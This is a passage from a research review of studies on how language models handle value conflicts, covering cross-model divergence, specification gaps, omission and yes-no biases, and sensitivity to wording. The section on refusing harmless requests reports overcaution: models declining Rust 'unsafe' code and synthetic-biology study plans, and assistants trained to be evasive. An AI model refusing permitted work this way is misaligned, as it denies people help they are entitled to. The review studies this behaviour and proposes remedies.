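Many researchers have tested finished language models on dilemmas without access to the models' training data. They report that different models often give different verdicts on the same dilemma, and that a single model often reverses its verdict when the wording changes. A reversal shows that the verdict is brittle. Disagreement between models is only weak evidence that the training data underdetermines a verdict, because models from different companies usually have different training data.

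### Divergence between models

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested what models do when two legitimate principles clash. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They then:

1. drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had reasoning models from Anthropic and OpenAI write a user request that set each pair in tension;
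2. added two versions of each request, in which the user already leaned towards one value or the other;
3. discarded failed attempts, which left more than 410,000 requests, and identified about 300,000 that were sufficiently different from one another.

In one request, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will cut IT costs by 50%.

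Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each request and value, Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and matched each response to a point on the scale. If $r_i^v$ is model $i$'s score on value $v$, the disagreement on request $x$ is

$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \text{SD}\big(r_1^v, \dots, r_{12}^v\big)$$

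where SD is the standard deviation. The researchers counted disagreement as high from 1.5 upwards, which is the value when six models score 2 and the other six score 5.

At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of the 300,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. One request asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so these rates do not measure how often ordinary users would get conflicting answers.

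Models from the same company also diverged. After removing similar requests, Zhang and colleagues found 9,245 requests on which Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were at least three points apart on one of the values. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version were that far apart on 10,160. Models from the same company probably share much of their preference data, though nobody outside the companies can check.

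Some priorities varied by company. Claude models expressed ethical responsibility more often than the others, OpenAI's models favoured efficiency, and Gemini and Grok favoured emotional depth. Other priorities varied between models with no clear pattern by company. For example, one model expressed business effectiveness 4.5 times as often as another. Zhang and colleagues suspect that developers pay less attention to these values in training.

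### Disagreement and gaps in the specification

The five OpenAI models offer a better test of underdetermination, because OpenAI trained them all to follow one published specification. Zhang and colleagues had three other models judge whether each response complied with it, and took the majority verdict. The table gives results for 1,000 requests of each kind and counts unclear cases as failures:

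| Outcome for the five OpenAI models | Random requests (%) | Requests on which the five disagree strongly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All comply | 76.1 | 17.9 |
| Some comply and some fail | 22.8 | 77.0 |
| All fail | 1.1 | 5.1 |

Zhang and colleagues focus on the bottom row. If five different answers all break the specification, its principles may contradict each other. For example, the specification tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but also restricts information that could be dangerous. A model asked for risky information that has legitimate research uses can break one principle by answering and the other by refusing. All five OpenAI models broke the specification on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least.

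The middle row is more relevant to the effect of training. In 77% of the high-disagreement cases, some models complied with the specification and others did not. A compliant answer was therefore possible, but training had not led every model to give one. In another 17.9%, all the answers complied but differed widely, so the specification did not determine which answer to give. For example, when one user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested safe alternatives.

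These figures depend on judges that often disagreed, with any two giving the same verdict on about 70% of responses. One disagreement was over whether a home-school science curriculum that leaves out evolution violates a principle of factual accuracy. In a summary of the study, Zhang and colleagues add that Claude models produced the list of values and did most of the scoring. They also say that gaps in the specification may not be the only cause of the divergence, since pretraining and the rest of the training process could contribute.

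### Stated and revealed priorities

A developer could try to learn a model's priorities by asking the model about them. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to such questions with their choices in 3,000 dilemmas that an AI system might face. In one, an AI has been told to grade a student's essay only on technique, but the essay contains a coded cry for help about the student's home. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 chose to alert a person, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not.

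The LitmusValues method sorts the values behind each option into 16 classes, such as care, privacy and truthfulness. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen option over those behind the other. The method then converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. All the flagship models ranked privacy first or second, but they differed on care. It was in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but tenth or eleventh for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Giving a model more time to reason made little difference.

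Chiu and colleagues then asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 direct questions, such as which of two values is more important to uphold. Both models ranked privacy 14th of 16 values in their answers, although it came first in their choices. The rank correlation between stated and revealed priorities was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. With only 16 values, neither figure is distinguishable from zero, so the models' stated priorities did not predict their choices in either direction.

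Claude's choices were also more consistent than its statements. Its revealed ranking agreed better across five kinds of setting (0.762, where 1 is perfect agreement) than its stated ranking did across five wordings of the question (0.550). *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) similarly reports that rewording the prompts changed scores on a values questionnaire by 9.3% but decisions in scenarios by only 2.5%, both measured as the standard deviation relative to the mean.

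A ranking of a model's values doesn't show how much of one value the model would give up for another. Privacy could rank first because the model gives it great weight, or because the dilemmas happened to involve serious breaches of privacy and minor losses of other values. This may be one reason why *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* found that its rankings, built from the stress-test data, predict a model's behaviour only some of the time.

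The form of the test can also change which value a model favours. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2025) introduces ConflictScope, which generates scenarios to compare any two values a developer chooses. It tests models with multiple-choice questions and open-ended requests from a simulated user. In the open-ended tests, models gave less priority to protective values such as harmlessness and more to personal values such as the user's autonomy. A developer who used only multiple-choice questions would therefore overestimate how cautious a model is in conversation. Putting a detailed ranking of values in the model's instructions brought its behaviour 14% closer to that ranking, but did not make the two match fully.

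### Omission bias and yes-no bias

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. The study found that models had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when the consequences of doing nothing change. Most models also had a bias towards answering "no", which the researchers did not find in people.

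404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who is on an important call when their roommate needs help. A model may answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call, and also "no" when asked whether to stay on it. In dilemmas adapted from Reddit, rewording the question this way changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. When the dilemma was about helping others, models chose the altruistic option about half the time if it required action, and 99.25% of the time if it required none. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

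To find the source of these biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version fine-tuned as a chatbot had strong omission and yes-no biases, while the version with only pretraining and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. This is good evidence that chatbot fine-tuning caused the biases in Llama, but it does not show which part of the fine-tuning was responsible, since that process included both instruction tuning and preference training. The comparison also covers only one model family.

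Ordinary preference labels would probably not correct this inconsistency. A labeller compares two responses to the same prompt, so a sensible-looking "no" can win under each wording, and no label penalises the contradiction. This is true of both conflict pairs and agreement pairs, so adding conflict pairs could teach a model which value to favour and still leave its verdicts sensitive to wording.

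In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test for omission bias. In one scenario, a friend could euthanise a badly injured deer. The first version of the question is whether to have the friend do it, and the second is whether to stop the friend, who is about to do it. A model that answers "no" to both leaves the deer alive and suffering in the first version and lets it die in the second.

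The researchers prompted a model to answer 657 such scenarios from the standpoint of five ethical theories, and kept the 218 on which at least two theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes. They then tested eight other models without any such prompting:

| Model | "No" to both (%) | "Yes" to both (%) | Same outcome both times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
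| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |

A model that answered at random would say "no" to both questions 25% of the time and "yes" to both equally often. The large gap between the two columns for most models is therefore better evidence of omission bias than the first column alone. Larger models in each family did better. Gemini 2.0 Flash was biased towards acting instead.

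On average, models answered "no" to both versions in 30% of the selected scenarios and 12% of a sample of the rejected ones. Omission bias was therefore stronger in scenarios where ethical theories conflict, which agreement-filtered data would tend to lack. Prompting models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias, but sometimes made them too ready to act.

### Separating the word from the verdict

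A "no" can mean that a model opposes an action, that it tends to produce the word "no", or that it favours whichever option comes second in the prompt. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these explanations using twenty dilemmas, ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and 1.35 million trials. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good. Let $p_+$ be how often a model chooses that course when doing so means answering "yes", and $p_-$ how often it does when that means answering "no". Then

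$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

where $z$ estimates the model's actual stance and $b$ the pull of the answer format. If $p_+$ is 0.3 and $p_-$ is 0.9, the model slightly favours the course ($z = 0.2$) but is strongly drawn to "no" ($b = -0.6$).

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest pull, at −0.91. Changing the order of the options showed that −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from its position. With neutral labels such as A and B, Sonnet 4.5 had no clear preference for approving or disapproving.

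OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite problem. Its overall pull was only −0.08, so it would pass an ordinary test with reversed questions. But with neutral labels and every order balanced, it still had a preference of +0.42 for the answer that expressed approval. The models' biases differ in kind and direction, so no single correction would work for every model. More reasoning greatly reduced some pulls towards words and positions but left others in place.

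Huang also explains why these biases matter most in close dilemmas. If $\theta$ is the model's stance, measured by separate ratings on a scale from −1 to 1, the two choice rates approximately follow

$$p_\pm = \sigma\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

where $m$ is the strength of the pull and $s$ is how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other. Suppose $m$ and $s$ are both 0.2. A model with no stance ($\theta = 0$) chooses the course 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. With a firm stance of 0.8, the rates are 99% and 95%. A test made up of easy cases would therefore hide the bias almost completely.

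When Huang let models state a decision in their own words and had a second model classify it, the results were much steadier than in yes-no tests. About 97.5% of the answers committed to one course of action. Two classifiers from different companies agreed on 99.3% of them and never assigned opposite decisions. The decisions also matched the separate ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87. Much of the instability in yes-no tests therefore comes from the answer format, and many models have a fairly stable stance on these dilemmas. However, the twenty dilemmas are well known and may have appeared in the models' training data.

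### Order, labels and point of view

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that merely changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" also changed models' moral choices, and concluded that some earlier findings about those choices do not hold. People are sensitive to order and wording too. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it is unsettled whether such effects are generally larger in models, although Cheung and colleagues found a clear difference for yes-no questions.

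van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured several kinds of change on 2,939 personal conflicts from Reddit. Four models decided who was at fault in each. The researchers first repeated the same prompt to see how often verdicts varied by chance, then changed the text or the instructions:

| Change | Verdicts that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the same prompt again) | 8.3 |
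| Small edits, such as a different time of day | 7.5 |
| A sentence that praises or blames someone | 10.8 |
| A different point of view | 24.3 |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8 |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5 |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0 |

Small edits had no effect beyond chance. Retelling the same story from another point of view, or asking for the explanation before the verdict, changed over a fifth of verdicts. The retold stories left out the forum's slang and customs, so some of the point-of-view effect could come from lost context.

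Verdicts were least stable in ambiguous cases. Across the changes to the text, verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed only the other person. This fits Huang's account of close dilemmas.

The 55% figure and Huang's finding that free answers are stable come from tests with different instructions, so they may not conflict. Huang told models to state a decision, while Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave them only the story, and about a fifth of the replies gave advice without a verdict. Models blamed the narrator in 38.2% of cases when asked for a verdict first, but in only 9.2% when given no instructions. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice don't request a verdict, so the lower figure may be closer to what they get.

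Adding a sentence to a prompt can also change which value a model favours. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), one added sentence favouring an option shifted choices by an average of 12.3 percentage points on DailyDilemmas, compared with 2.5 points between identical runs. Some of that shift may be reasonable, since the sentence can contain relevant information. The results in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), where a model acts as an agent in a simulated company, are harder to defend. The behaviour of DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2 varied by about 71 percentage points across rewrites that should not have mattered. Rewording the sentences had a strong effect, while changing the name of the traded stock had little.

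### Refusing harmless requests

Deployed models often face a tradeoff between caution and helpfulness when a request looks dangerous but probably isn't. The stress test found many needless refusals. Some models declined to outline a study plan for synthetic biology. Others declined to write code using the "unsafe" feature of Rust, a standard part of the programming language that has nothing to do with hacking. The larger models refused the Rust request, while the smaller ones answered it.

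Claude models refused potentially problematic requests up to seven times as often as other models, though they usually explained why and offered alternatives. OpenAI's o3 most often refused without elaboration. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of Claude Opus 4's refusals on biology to a separate safety classifier that blocks certain requests, so the refusal rates don't only reflect what the models learned from preferences.

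Early preference training offers one explanation for overcautious replies. When Bai and colleagues trained an assistant at Anthropic in 2022, it tended to become evasive if they gave harmlessness too much influence. The model learned what to avoid from harmlessness labels, which marked the more harmful of two replies. But the data had few examples of excellent replies to difficult requests, such as replies that decline the dangerous part and engage with the person's problem, so the model could easily score well by being evasive.

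An agreement filter could make this problem worse. If its harmlessness reward model overrates refusals, as in the yogurt example, the filter drops pairs in which a useful answer beats a needless refusal. Those pairs could have corrected the model. This effect is inferred from how the filter works, and no experiment has measured it.

Developers can instead add such examples. *FalseReject* (2025) provides 16,000 requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, with answers that explain why the context is safe. Fine-tuning on them substantially reduced needless refusals without making the models less safe overall. This supports the idea that the missing examples matter, but the training used model answers rather than preference pairs, and each request had a clear right response.

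A developer can check whether a model has learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or has only become more compliant, by pairing each harmless request with a harmful one that resembles it. For example, a request for a synthetic biology study plan could be paired with a request for steps to make a virus spread more easily. If refusals fall on the harmless requests and stay high on the harmful ones, the model has learned the difference. If they fall on both, the new data has only made the model give more weight to helpfulness relative to avoiding harm.

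### An experiment that could isolate the filter

None of these studies can show whether filtering caused a model's behaviour. Developers rarely publish their preference data, and commercial models differ in pretraining, specifications, instruction tuning and safety classifiers. Even for an open model with public data, such as Olmo, researchers would need to compare it with a version trained without the filter.

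They could produce both versions themselves. Starting from one instruction-tuned model, they would collect a large set of prompts and sample many responses to each. People would then rate every response separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. From these ratings, the researchers would build four training sets of equal size, using the same prompts in each:

- agreement pairs only;
- 90% agreement pairs and 10% conflict pairs in which the more helpful response wins;
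- the same mixture, but the more harmless response wins each conflict;
- the same mixture, with each conflict decided by people who follow a written policy.

The second and third sets correct a weakness in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which every conflict label favoured helpfulness. If the two sets pushed the model in opposite directions, the cause would be the labels rather than the mere presence of conflict pairs. The researchers would also need to match average response quality across the sets. Otherwise the conflict pairs might affect the model only because their responses were better or worse.

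They would train about ten models on each set, with different random seeds. If training on agreement pairs left each run equally likely to reach either verdict on a dilemma, three runs would all agree 25% of the time, but ten would do so only 0.2% of the time. More dilemmas cannot replace more seeds, because a run that happens to learn a high weight on helpfulness will lean the same way on many dilemmas.

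The test would use new dilemmas on topics absent from the training data. For each dilemma, people would confirm that no response in a large sample is best on both objectives. The researchers would pose every dilemma in several equivalent forms, reversing the order of the options, the yes-no wording and which option requires action. They would also ask for a decision in free text. They would use held-out agreement pairs to check that all the models are equally competent when the objectives don't conflict.

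Different results would point to different causes:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Agreement-only models differ between seeds, and the others do not | The filtered data left the verdict underdetermined |
| Agreement-only models all give the starting model's verdict | Earlier training filled the gap |
| Agreement-only models all give a new verdict | The agreement pairs or the optimiser pushed the model one way |
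| Models from all four sets reverse when the wording changes | The verdicts are brittle for a reason other than the filter |

The researchers should repeat the experiment with a second family of models, because one family's earlier training might favour the tradeoff in the labels. They could also vary the share of conflict pairs to find out how few are enough. The training would be affordable. Forty runs would take about 27 hours if each took 40 minutes, the time Xu and colleagues needed for 10,000 prompts on eight GPUs. Most of the cost would be paying people to rate the responses and check the dilemmas.
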